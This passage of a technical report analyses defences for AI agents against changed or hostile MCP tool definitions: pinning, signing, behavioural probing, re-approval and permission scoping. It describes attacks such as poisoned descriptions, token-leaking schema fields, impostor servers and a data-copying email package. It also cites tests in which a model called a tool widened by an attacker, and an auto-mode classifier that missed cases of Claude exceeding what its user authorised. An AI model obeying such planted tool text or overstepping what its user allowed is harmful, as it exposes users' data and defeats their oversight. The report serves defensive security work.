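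Booth and colleagues suggest tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from and using that information in access decisions. Their proposal comes closest to the check that was missing at Tymshare. A host can record that a stranger's message was in the context before the agent sent the contract, but it can't observe whether the model acted because of that message. A cautious rule would therefore have to restrict everything the agent does after it reads outside text, which is almost everything for an agent that handles email.

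## Pinning and signing tool definitions

An agent that reads hostile text can misuse its permissions, so it helps to keep such text away from the model. Pinning does this for tool definitions that a supplier changes after approval. The host records a fingerprint of the definition that the user or administrator approved and refuses any that doesn't match. In a related technique, signing, the publisher attaches proof of origin to the definition.

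### How a pin works

The fingerprint is a hash. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and there is no publicly known practical way to write a different text that produces it.

A host could pin a server's tools as follows:

1. The host fetches the server's complete tool list, which may arrive in several pages, and any general instructions the server provides.
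2. It puts each definition into a standard form, so that differences without meaning, such as the order of the fields, disappear.
3. It calculates a hash from every field that the model reads, along with the fields that affect the host or the approval screen.
4. If the reviewer approves the tool, the host stores the hash and the full text with the approval.
5. Whenever the host fetches the list again, it repeats steps 2 and 3 and compares the new hashes with the stored ones.
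6. If a hash matches, the host passes the definition to the model. If it doesn't match, or if a tool has no stored hash, the host keeps the definition out of the model's context and refuses calls to the tool.

Without the check for missing hashes, a supplier could leave the approved tools unchanged and add a hostile one. *MCP*, the documentation for ai-tool-guard, a library for agent developers, describes a comparison function that reports both new and changed tools. Hashing each tool separately also helps, because a legitimate server may list different tools for callers with different access rights.

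Suppose the supplier of the weather tool adds two words to its description on Wednesday. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Fetch | Second sentence of the description | Hash | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, at approval | Use it for questions about rain. | `5d0e…91c4` | Stores the hash |
| Tuesday | Use it for questions about rain. | `5d0e…91c4` | Passes the definition to the model |
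| Wednesday | Use it for questions about rain or snow. | `b81f…07aa` | Blocks the tool |

The change is harmless, but the new hash is unrelated to the old one, so a reviewer needs the stored text to see what changed.

The host can notice a change only when it fetches the tool list, and the server suggests how long to cache that list. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1, simulated a server that returned a legitimate list first and a malicious one afterwards. When the client followed the server's five-minute lifetime, the pin detected the change after five minutes. Capping the lifetime at one minute cut detection to one minute, but the client made six list requests instead of two over twelve checks. This delay is less dangerous than it seems for poisoned descriptions, because the model reads the approved copy until the next fetch, but the server's code may already have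 changed.

### Why the standard form matters

Tool definitions arrive as JSON, a text format that allows the same content to be written in several ways. One server library may put `name` before `description` and another may put it after, and some add line breaks. These differences change a hash of the raw text even when the definition itself is the same.

Published rules for a standard form solve most of this. Assay (2026), an open-source security tool for agents, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers and spaces. Its code library applies the scheme to a definition and then hashes the result with SHA-256.

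Both texts must be prepared in the same way before hashing, or their hashes can differ even when the description hasn't changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, studied a scanner that had reviewed the short server descriptions in the official MCP registry and stored each verdict with a hash of the text. Bharti compared 18,543 of these verdicts with the current descriptions and found 781 apparent changes. In 34 of them (4.4%), the hashes differed only because the scanner had stripped whitespace before hashing and the comparison hadn't.

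The jkelly-dev1 project tested cleaning up the text of tool definitions as well as sorting their fields. The cleaning merged repeated spaces, deleted invisible characters and replaced some unusual letter forms with ordinary ones. It removed one false alarm, caused by a harmless change in spacing, but hid one attack, in which the supplier added invisible characters that make a description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads. Sorting the fields did not hide any attacks. A host should therefore standardise the structure, leave the text unchanged and accept an occasional false alarm about spacing.

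### What a pin must cover

To measure how much the choice of fields matters, the same project's developer wrote eight hostile changes and three harmless ones, then tested them against pins that covered different parts of a definition. The results below all use a standard form that doesn't change the wording.

| What the hash covers | Hostile changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
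| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Every field that MCP defines | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| The whole definition as it arrived | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |

One person chose the eight changes, so these figures don't estimate how many real attacks a pin would stop. But they show that pinning only the name and description, the fields many approval screens display, leaves most of the definition unprotected.

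One of the missed changes uses a feature added in the July 2026 revision. A server can mark a parameter with `x-mcp-header`, which makes the client copy that parameter's value into a header of its web request, where proxies and other equipment along the route can read it. Under the Model Context Protocol, server developers should not mark passwords or tokens this way. A supplier who adds the mark after approval can expose a token without changing the description or misleading the model.

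jkelly-dev1 tested five of the other missed changes in 120 calls, half to Claude Opus 5 and half to GPT-5.6 Terra, and most made no measurable difference to the models' behavior. The exception was a schema widened with a new parameter that defaulted to an outside address. Claude refused the request in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six. jkelly-dev1 describes this as one model executing the attack, but that overstates the result, because neither model filled in the outside address. Six trials are also too few to outweigh Shaikh and Montaruli's larger test, in which attacks through annotation fields succeeded about a quarter of the time.

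A complete pin would cover at least these parts:

| Part | What a supplier could do if the pin left it out |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of tools and arguments | Give the model new instructions |
| Input and output schemas | Ask the agent for new kinds of data |
| Annotations | Remove a confirmation prompt |
| Server instructions | Steer the model without editing any tool |
| Web address or launch command | Put a different server behind the same definitions |
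| Package version and contents | Run different code on the user's computer |

Server instructions are easy to forget because a client gets them through a separate discovery request, not with the tool list. The Model Context Protocol describes them as optional guidance for models on using the server effectively. A supplier could put a hostile sentence in them without changing any tool definition.

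The address or launch command has to come from the host's own configuration. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, an impostor server copied a trusted server's name and one of its tool definitions exactly. The copy matched a pin filed under the server's stated name, but counted as an unapproved tool when the pin was filed under the launch command.

The host determines which fields of a tool definition the model reads. According to jkelly-dev1, Anthropic's API accepts only a name, a description and an input schema for each tool, so a host must drop the remaining fields or copy them into the description. Hashing the whole definition is simpler than tracking which fields reach the model. The host should hash the definition as it arrived, because MCP's Python SDK discards fields it doesn't recognise.

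### Schemas that refer to outside documents

The eighth hostile change escaped all twenty combinations of fields and standard forms in the project. It relied on a schema that points to a document elsewhere on the internet. The weather tool's schema, for example, could define its argument like this:

```json
"town": { "$ref": "https://example.com/town.json" }
```

The supplier could then rewrite `town.json` without altering a single character of the pinned definition.

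The July 2026 revision permits a wider range of schemas but restricts references to outside documents. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) prohibits software from fetching these documents automatically. Software may offer a setting to fetch them, but the setting must be off by default and should limit the addresses it can reach. If a schema fails to validate because a reference is unresolved, the software should reject the schema instead of treating it as permission to send anything.

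A client that follows all these rules and keeps the default setting doesn't have the gap, because it never loads the outside document. The gap can reappear because rejection is only a recommendation, so a client may instead skip the missing part and accept any value for `town`. It can also reappear if an administrator turns fetching on, since no rule then requires the host to hash what it fetches. *SEP-2106* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), the proposal behind these rules, justifies them as protection against servers that make a host contact internal addresses or download huge files. It doesn't discuss changes after approval.

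A host can refuse to pin any definition that references an outside document, since the document could change later. It could also fetch the document once, hash it with the definition and keep using that copy. Icons need similar care, because a definition can link to an image that the supplier can later replace. The model may never see the image, but a user may rely on a familiar logo when approving a call.

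### Signed definitions and the ETDI proposal

With a pin, the host can detect that a definition has changed but not who changed it. In 2025, Bhatt and colleagues proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which uses digital signatures to add this information. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Under ETDI, the weather tool's publisher would give each definition a version number and list the permissions the tool needs, often as OAuth scopes. Any change to the definition would require a new version and a new signature. The client would then go through these steps:

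1. It checks the signature against the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older, a local policy decides whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
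6. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

In an extended form of signing, an identity provider issues a token that names the tool, its version and its scopes. The client then needs to trust a few identity providers instead of collecting a key from every developer. A provider can also revoke the credentials of a tool that turns out to be hostile.

Step 4 is weaker than the proposal's own principles require. Bhatt and colleagues call versions immutable, so a changed definition under an old version number is a clear sign of error or attack. Their procedure still lets a user accept the changed definition by answering a prompt. Refusing it outright would be safer.

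ETDI would also miss Bhatt and colleagues' own wallpaper example, in which a change to the code alone makes the tool search the user's documents. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the underlying service accepts. But the provider could add the document search without changing that contract, and the signature and hash would both remain valid.

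Bhatt and colleagues provide working code for ETDI, which shows that it can be built, but they report no tests against attacks, no timings and no user studies. They acknowledge that publishers would have to manage keys securely, that checks would add delay, and that ETDI needs wide adoption by tool publishers and host developers.

ETDI is not part of the MCP standard. Its code is available as *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, a separate version of the Python SDK that also works with existing servers. Developers have to choose to use it, and it can verify tool definitions only if their publishers sign them.

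A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would require every server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each tool. The proposal was still open on May 1, 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from MCP Hangar, a software project that already offers similar checks. In late November, Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals did not include SEP-1766 or any title that referred to signing, hashing or versioning tool definitions. Under Model Context Protocol's guidelines, a proposal stays a draft until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it.

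SEP-1766 would be useful mainly as a shared way to calculate hashes. A hostile supplier who rewrites a definition can publish a correct hash of the new text, so each host would still have to keep its own record of the old hash.

SEP-1763 would standardise interceptors, programs that inspect or block MCP messages on their way between client and server. An interceptor could enforce pins for hosts that don't support them. WorkOS reported in August that this proposal was also still a draft, although it had its own working group. Hosts can pin tools before either proposal is finished, since they can calculate and compare hashes without help from the server.

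### What a signature, a pin and a review establish

These checks are easy to confuse because a product can use the word "verified" for any of them. The postmark-mcp attack shows how they differ. Version 1.0.16 of this email package began sending copies of messages to its developer.

| Check | What it establishes | Effect on version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who published the package | The developer could have signed it like any other version |
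| Pin on the tool definitions | The definitions are unchanged | They matched, so the pin would have allowed it |
| Pin on the package contents | The code is unchanged | The pin would have blocked it for anyone who had approved an earlier version |
| Review of the code | A reviewer judged it harmless | A careful reviewer could have found the added line |

Signing would also have exposed the package as an imitation if users had expected Postmark's own key, because the package would not have been signed with it. A valid signature from an unknown developer would have shown only that the same developer had published every version.

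A pin does not protect against a tool that was already hostile when the user approved it. The hash matches every time, and the model keeps reading the same poisoned description. As jkelly-dev1 notes, a pin proves that a definition is unchanged, not that it is safe. Somebody has to examine the text before the host stores the hash, and neither scanners nor people do this reliably.

Pinning or signing a remote server's tool definitions does not cover the code that runs on the server. For example, the operator can start selling a record of every town that users look up, and the pin and signature will still be valid.

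Pins can also delay security fixes. A user whose local server is pinned to version 1.4.2 keeps running that version after the developer releases 1.4.3 to fix a serious flaw. On a remote server, the operator can usually fix the code without changing the definition, so the pin causes no delay. But some protections are part of the definition. Shi and colleagues defended flawed servers by adding security guidance to their tool descriptions, and a strict pin would block those tools until someone approved the new text. Whoever manages the pins therefore needs a quick way to review urgent fixes.

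### Checking behaviour at the time of use

A host could test what a tool does instead of relying on its description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for doing this when an impostor copies a trusted tool's description, or when a trusted tool changes its behaviour without changing its definition. The software company Vercel provides ready-made functions for hashing definitions, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that hashing can't detect such changes.

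When someone approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs, called probes, and records the responses. Before a later use, it sends the tool a secret random selection of the same probes. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and gives each pair of old and new responses a score *d* between 0 for no difference and 1 for the greatest difference. The tool's distance from its recorded behaviour is the average over *m* probes:

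D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

ProbeID refuses the tool if D is greater than

s + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

Here *s* is the distance between the trusted tool's two sets of answers when it is given the same probes twice, and δ is the accepted risk of error, which the researchers set at 5%. For a tool that always gives the same answers, *s* is 0. The limit is then 0.06 with 512 probes, so even a fairly small average difference leads to refusal. With only seven probes, the limit is 0.51, and a tool whose answers have changed substantially can still pass.

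ProbeID can also choose between several tools with the same description. It picks the tool whose behaviour is closest to the recorded behaviour, or none if the two closest are nearly tied. The number of probes needed rises slowly with the number of tools. If every wrong tool is at least 0.2 further from the record than the right one, the researchers' formula requires 300 probes to choose among 10 tools and 415 to choose among 100.

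A test with stored tool responses placed each trusted tool among eight impostors that had copied its description. ProbeID picked the trusted tool in 95.6% of cases, and a simple check for identical responses did just as well. Methods that used only descriptions did little better than chance, which was one in nine. ProbeID's errors came from impostors whose responses matched the trusted tool's on every available probe. The test was somewhat easier because it left out tools that could not be told apart from any of their impostors.

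In the more realistic test, an agent worked on 16 tasks with four servers. The researchers had replaced the servers' tools with versions that returned wrong values.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected by wrong values | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | None | 102 |

ProbeID refused none of the unaltered tools. The remaining wrong values all came from two tools whose probes never triggered the changed behaviour. One needed data created by an earlier call, and the probes hadn't created any. The other was the tool with only seven possible probes. The agent completed every task in both conditions by the benchmark's measure, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would not have noticed the wrong values.

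Chen and colleagues also monitored 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks, with every server pinned to an exact version. The responses of seven tools changed anyway, though none of the changes appeared malicious. Three were weather tools that returned new content. The answers from a tool that recommends Amazon documentation changed gradually until they were completely different. The other three tools' responses changed after a reinstallation, because they relied on a dependency with no fixed version and the format of its error messages had changed. A package pin should therefore fix the versions of the package's dependencies too.

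These results also show why ProbeID would be awkward for everyday use. A weather tool's answers are supposed to change, so a strict comparison could reject the tool even when it works correctly. A full check can require 512 calls, which takes minutes with a slow remote tool. The probes also run the tool for real, and testing an email tool this way could send hundreds of messages from the user's account. The researchers therefore limit the probes to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox.

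ProbeID compares only responses, so it can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the data. postmark-mcp would have passed if it returned the same confirmation after the malicious update. The method best suits tools with stable answers, such as calculators and unit converters, where a wrong value could do harm.

### Registries and directories as holders of a fixed copy

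Each host that pins a tool has to record the tool's definition itself, and a user who starts using the tool after a hostile change pins the hostile version. A central directory could avoid this by reviewing a definition once and giving every host the same stored copy.

A host can't use the official MCP registry to check whether a tool definition has changed. According to Bharti, a server's entry includes a description of at most 100 characters but not the tool list or schemas. The registry does confirm who published a server, through a GitHub account or ownership of a web domain. According to Real Python (2026), it doesn't require signed code or review what a server does.

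An app directory or an operating system could go further by storing the reviewed definitions and passing them to hosts instead of the live ones. If a supplier rewrote a description, the new version wouldn't reach anyone until the directory approved it. A company can do the same for its own staff with a gateway, a program between its hosts and outside servers that supplies the approved copy. In either case, the model has to receive the stored copy. If a directory reviews a tool but lets hosts fetch definitions directly from the supplier, the review doesn't cover any changes the supplier makes later.

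The directory also has to record exactly which text it reviewed. After removing the whitespace errors, Bharti found 747 scanner verdicts, about 4% of the total, that applied to descriptions the registry no longer published. Of these, 379 were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. The stored hashes revealed the problem, and the scanner now marks a verdict as stale when its hash no longer matches that of the current description.

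## Asking for approval again after a change

A pin keeps a changed tool away from the model, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the new version. Re-approval suspends an approval when the tool or server changes, until someone has reviewed the change. It is the practical answer to a basic problem, since consent to one tool doesn't cover a different one. How much it protects depends on how closely the reviewer looks, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

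### Which changes should suspend an approval

A host that asks for approval after every change will ask users to approve many spelling corrections. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured the effects of asking less often. It compared the tool definitions in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and counted the approval requests a user would have received under different rules.

| The host asks again if | Requests | What passes without a request |
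|---|---|---|
| The description, title or input schema changes | 2,004 | Nothing in these fields |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | New wording in a description |
| A call that used to work might now fail | 617 | New wording and new optional arguments |
| The tool accepts something it didn't accept before | 645 | New wording |

Under every rule, the host would also have asked about 907 newly added tools. None of the rules detects a change that affects only the code.

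The third rule is the usual test of whether an update is compatible, but it is a poor test of whether an approval should continue. For example, Desktop Commander is a server with a tool for running commands. In version 0.1.35, that tool gained an optional `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check. But a company that had restricted the agent's commands on the assumption that it would use one particular shell could no longer rely on the restriction.

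Ameur and colleagues propose the fourth rule, under which the host asks for approval again when a tool gains an argument or accepts a wider range of values, but not when the schema only becomes stricter. The rule catches 412 changes that a compatibility check misses. The researchers count at least 76 of these that involved an argument with real consequences, such as one that determines where data goes. Many of the other requests would be about minor additions.

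The fourth rule saves requests mainly by ignoring descriptions, where tool poisoning usually happens. In 807 cases, only the description or title had changed. A host that applied the rule but also asked about these cases would make at least about 1,450 requests, at most about a quarter fewer than if it asked about every change. Ameur and colleagues exclude hostile descriptions from their method's scope, so their figure of 645 is a fair estimate of the requests needed to control a tool's inputs, but not of those needed to stop rug pulls.

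The SchemaCaps prototype also suspends every tool on a server if the server's launch command or reported name changes.

### What happens while the change waits for review

With a local server, the host can keep running the old package until someone approves the new one. The old code still matches the old definition, so the agent can continue its work. As with any pinned package, security fixes also have to wait for approval.

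A remote server's operator may already have replaced the tool's code. The host then has to either withdraw the tool or keep showing the model a definition that may no longer be accurate. Withdrawing it is safer, because the same call can have different effects in different versions. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's own MCP server. If a request to create a repository gave only its name, version 1.3.0 made the repository public and version 1.4.0 made it private. A call written for version 1.4.0 could therefore expose a private project if it reached version 1.3.0, as can happen when an operator reverses an update.

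When a new version of a tool exceeds what the user approved, the SchemaCaps prototype suspends the tool by hiding it from the model and refusing calls to it, with a stated reason. The user can approve the new version, approve it with tighter limits on its arguments, or reject it. If a later release no longer exceeds what the user approved, the prototype lifts the suspension without asking the user again.

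An agent that runs overnight has nobody available to approve a changed tool. Codex CLI refused every call that needed approval when Yao and colleagues ran it without an interactive user. The same policy for changed tools would stop a nightly job until morning, and people under pressure to restart it might approve the change too quickly. If the job continued instead, the agent would be following unreviewed instructions with nobody watching.

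### What the reviewer sees and who decides

A notice that "the weather server has changed" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge. A useful one puts the approved version next to the new one and explains what the difference would mean:

| | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Use it for questions about rain. | Use it for questions about rain or travel. |
| Arguments | `town` | `town`, `travel_dates` |
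| Web address | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Data the server receives | The name of a town | The name of a town and when the user will be there |

The last row matters most to the user, and it is the hardest to produce automatically because the host has to work out what a new argument does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can find out afterwards what happened. A raw comparison of two schemas doesn't directly show any of this.

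According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline include every parameter, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values. An attacker could hide the important part of a changed tool description off-screen in the same way, so a change notice should wrap long lines and mark characters that don't normally display.

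The user, an administrator or an automated check could make the decision. Bhatt and colleagues would send each new version back to the user, who knows what the tool is for but may not understand a schema. An administrator can decide once for the whole company. For critical agents, Microsoft recommends a formal review of every change to a tool description. It also wants each outside server to have a documented owner before anyone uses it in production, though its own invoice scenario shows that having an owner is not enough.

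### How often approved tools change

Three studies from 2026 help to estimate how many reviews to expect, although they observed different things.

| Study | What it compared | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Registry entries of 8,900 servers with more than one published version | 51.1% of servers |
| Bharti | Registry entries over 89 days | 11.9% of servers within 30 days |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in the first and latest versions of 515 servers | 54.6% of the initial tools |

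Kraishan looked at the description, packages and web addresses in each server's registry entry. In 40.6% of the 8,900 servers, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the wording or the destination changed. For 370 servers (4.2%), the web address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover.

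The figure of 51.1% leaves out servers that published only one version, which API Evangelist (2026) puts at 59.5% of the registry. About 21% of all 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census changed what they advertised. Among servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was less than a day. Many users install a server long after its first corrections, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation is out of date almost at once.

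Bharti found that 11.9% of servers changed some part of their registry entry within 30 days, and 3.3% changed the description. Three-quarters of the servers never changed their entries during the study.

Neither Kraishan's version comparison nor Bharti's study included live tool descriptions, which the registry doesn't store. A supplier can rewrite every tool on a server without changing its registry entry, or update the entry alone.

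*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. The first figure is more relevant here because a withdrawn tool needs no new approval. In npm packages, the most common changes were rewritten descriptions and newly added tools. The study covers whole version histories of different lengths, so it doesn't give a monthly rate.

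### The workload for 200 servers

Suppose a company has approved 200 servers that change at the rates in Bharti's data.

| What the company counts | Rate | Result over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with any change to their entry | 11.9% in 30 days | About 24 servers |
| Servers with a changed description | 3.3% in 30 days | About 7 servers |
| All description changes, including repeats | 2.04 per 1,000 servers a day | About 12 changes |
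| Description changes on servers ten weeks old | 0.7 per 1,000 servers a day | About 4 changes |

The company would have to review about 7 to 24 servers each month, or do somewhat more reviews if it examined every repeat change separately. At 15 minutes each, 24 reviews would take six hours. A company that mostly uses established servers could expect fewer reviews, because new servers change much more often than older ones.

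A reviewer who reads tool definitions as well as registry entries could have much more work. The third-party servers in the SchemaCaps study had 1,895 changed definitions across 228 upgrades, or about eight per upgrade. If all 24 reviews covered upgrades like these, the reviewer would compare about 200 definitions. The official reference servers averaged only one changed definition for every three upgrades.

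Grouping related changes would considerably reduce the work of reviewing them. For example, one server for controlling mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools. If the host sent 37 separate approval requests, the reviewer might stop reading them. A single notice could instead show the two arguments and list the affected tools.

### Why checking the busiest servers is not enough

A company with limited time might recheck only the servers that have changed most often. Bharti tested this policy by ranking servers on their past changes and rechecking the top 5%. It caught only about 20% of the servers already in the registry whose descriptions later changed. Including servers that joined after the ranking, it caught about 10%.

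Past changes help predict future ones. In the second half of the study, descriptions changed on 13.8% of the servers that had an earlier change, compared with 2.8% of the others. But far more servers had no earlier change. If 10 of the company's 200 servers had one, these rates would produce one or two changed descriptions among those 10 and about five among the other 190.

The policy is even worse against a deliberate rug pull, because a supplier who leaves a tool unchanged for months to gain users' trust has the clean history that puts a server at the bottom of the list. There is also little reason to limit checks for changes, since software can compare the hashes of every definition with very little computation, leaving people to review only the definitions that have changed. Bharti recommends this for registry descriptions, along with a regular check of the whole catalogue.

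### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to re-approval is that people will click "Allow" without reading. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

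Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

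The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated alternative. Even so, refusals became much rarer as requests accumulated, which is consistent with people no longer reading them.

People also turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

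All these studies concern requests to perform an action, such as running a command. None tested whether people notice a hostile change to a tool they have already approved. A notice about a tool change would be much rarer than a command prompt, so it might get more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which shows that they do engage with some dialogs. However, they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, whereas to reject a hostile change they would have to find something wrong with a tool that has worked well so far.

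The rarity of attacks also gives reviewers little reason to expect one. Kraishan's scanner recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code and found no openly hostile instructions. It would have missed disguised ones, but honest changes must still outnumber hostile ones by a wide margin, so a reviewer could approve changes for years without meeting an attack.

### Ranking changes, using specialists and asking less

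Ranking changes by risk would reduce the number of approval requests, if the ranking is right. Ameur and colleagues tried a simple version that looked for arguments with suspicious names, such as those suggesting a web address. It flagged 84 changes, of which 66 proved significant, and missed 10 other significant ones. In a staged test, it also let a deployment tool reach environments beyond the one the user had approved, because the argument name `env` matched none of its patterns.

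Their stricter rule doesn't rely on names. In a test on 600 generated changes, its first version let through, without requiring approval, 27 of the 330 that gave an agent more freedom. The corrected version let none of them through, but would have required approval for 46% of the harmless changes. No comparable rule exists for descriptions, and the scanners discussed earlier both miss attacks and raise many false alarms. Ranking is therefore more useful for deciding which changes to examine first than for deciding which to skip.

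Sending changes to a security team is a better way to deal with approval fatigue. The team can handle 24 reviews a month, and its decision covers every employee, so employees don't have to stop work to read schemas. The team can also ask the supplier why a description changed. Its members might become careless too, but the company can test this by occasionally adding a known bad change to the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

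A catalogue operator can do some of a security team's work for people who work alone. Docker (2025) announced that it would pin each MCP server in its catalogue to a particular commit, a fixed version of the source code, and use AI agents to audit the code. This helps most when the operator reviews each new version before users receive it. An auditing agent also has to read the supplier's text, so an attacker could use a hostile description to try to influence it as well.

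A third response is to ask people for approval less often and restrict what agents can do. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model judges actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It also blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and allowed only six that the tester had rejected.

Its results on real incidents were weaker. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the model missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The model checks actions, not changes to tools, so it could stop some of the harm from a hostile description but wouldn't replace a review of the description.

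Asking users to approve fewer routine actions should make re-approval work better. A developer who has already clicked through 50 command prompts that day is unlikely to read a notice that a weather tool has changed, but might read it if it were the day's only request. Removing these prompts is only safe if something else, such as a sandbox, limits the actions that no longer need approval.

### What hosts do now

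Few products have adopted re-approval for tool definitions. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and ran four of them. They found none that was known to ask again when a tool's input schema became wider, although they couldn't determine the behaviour of two. The main differences are in what each product compares:

| Product | What happens when a tool definition changes |
|---|---|
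| VS Code | The approval continues if the tool has the same identifier |
| Claude Code | A saved "always allow" rule continues to match the server and tool names |
| Vercel's AI SDK | The software flags any change, if the developer has turned on this check |
| mcp-scan | The scanner compared the description but not the schema |
| Copilot Studio | In some configurations, a new description takes effect without re-approval |

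The renewed prompts in Cursor and VS Code cover a server's configuration, not its tool definitions.

Some hosts are slow to register tool changes. A post on Cursor's user forum describes a test server that added a tool during a session and notified the client. Cursor ignored the notification until the session restarted, and the user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code.

Companies can add the check outside the host. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway that compares tool schemas with a stored baseline and uses a hash of each tool's description and schema to detect rug pulls. A gateway can protect employees who use several hosts, as long as all their traffic goes through it.

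### Whether the protocol should require it

The Model Context Protocol lets the host decide whether to ask for approval again after a tool changes. The host is well placed to decide because it stores the approvals, controls the screen and can detect whether anyone is available to answer. It can also start asking again without waiting for suppliers to adopt a new standard. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) also placed this responsibility on the host side, urging clients to show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change.

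More than a year later, the survey by Ameur and colleagues suggests that most hosts still don't do this, which strengthens the case for a common requirement. The ETDI proposal would build one into the protocol. SEP-1766, the proposal for publishing hashes of tool definitions, would also have an administrator approve new hashes, according to MCP Hangar. Kraishan wants the registry to keep every version of a server's tool definitions, publish the differences, and require new consent when a server moves to another host. The registry could do this only for changes that suppliers report, so hosts would still have to check remote servers themselves.

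Dangerous calls can go unconfirmed when responsibility for confirming them is split between the server and the host. MCP lets a server ask the user a question through the host, but doesn't specify what the server should do if the host can't pass the question on. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask before a destructive action by default, but 130 of them can still run without a human answer if the host can't relay the question. The developer of one server had turned off its own confirmation, reasoning that clients already control destructive calls, but many clients don't.

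The protocol could sensibly forbid clients from applying an old approval to a changed definition until someone authorised has accepted the change, and let the host choose how to obtain that acceptance. A company could then send changes to its security team, while a personal host could show them to the user. MCP already has a similar rule for proxies, which must obtain consent for each client separately.

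The protocol can't make hosts comply, but a firm requirement would give testers and corporate buyers something to check. The requirement would also have to cover hosts that don't request approval for individual tools, which is the default in 32 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined. Those hosts have no tool approval to suspend, so a change would have to suspend the user's original approval of the server connection.

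## Limiting what each tool and task may do

Reviewers will sometimes approve a hostile change, and they may never hear about a change to a remote server's code. Permission scoping still helps because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change. It limits the tools, data and actions available to an agent for a given user, server or task. A misled model may still request something harmful, but the host or the service refuses requests outside those limits. This applies least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should get only the permissions its job requires.

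### The three-part rule

An agent's action should go ahead only if the user's rights, the agent's grant and the task's policy all permit it. The user's rights cover what the person could do without an agent. The agent's grant covers what the user or an administrator lets this agent do, through its enabled tools and OAuth scopes. The task's policy covers what the current request needs. If U, G and T are the sets of actions that each permits, the agent can perform only the actions in all three sets:

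allowed = U ∩ G ∩ T

Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether the bank details on file for one supplier, Harlow Paper, are still valid. The agent can look up suppliers and invoices, send email and call an outside company's verification service.

| Action | Analyst's rights | Agent's grant | Task's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Harlow Paper's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send its account number to the checking service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
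| Read the last thirty unpaid invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read Harlow Paper's record, if the analyst has no access to it | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the attacker wanted the unpaid invoices. Both the analyst and the agent had permission to read them, so only a task policy could have blocked the request.

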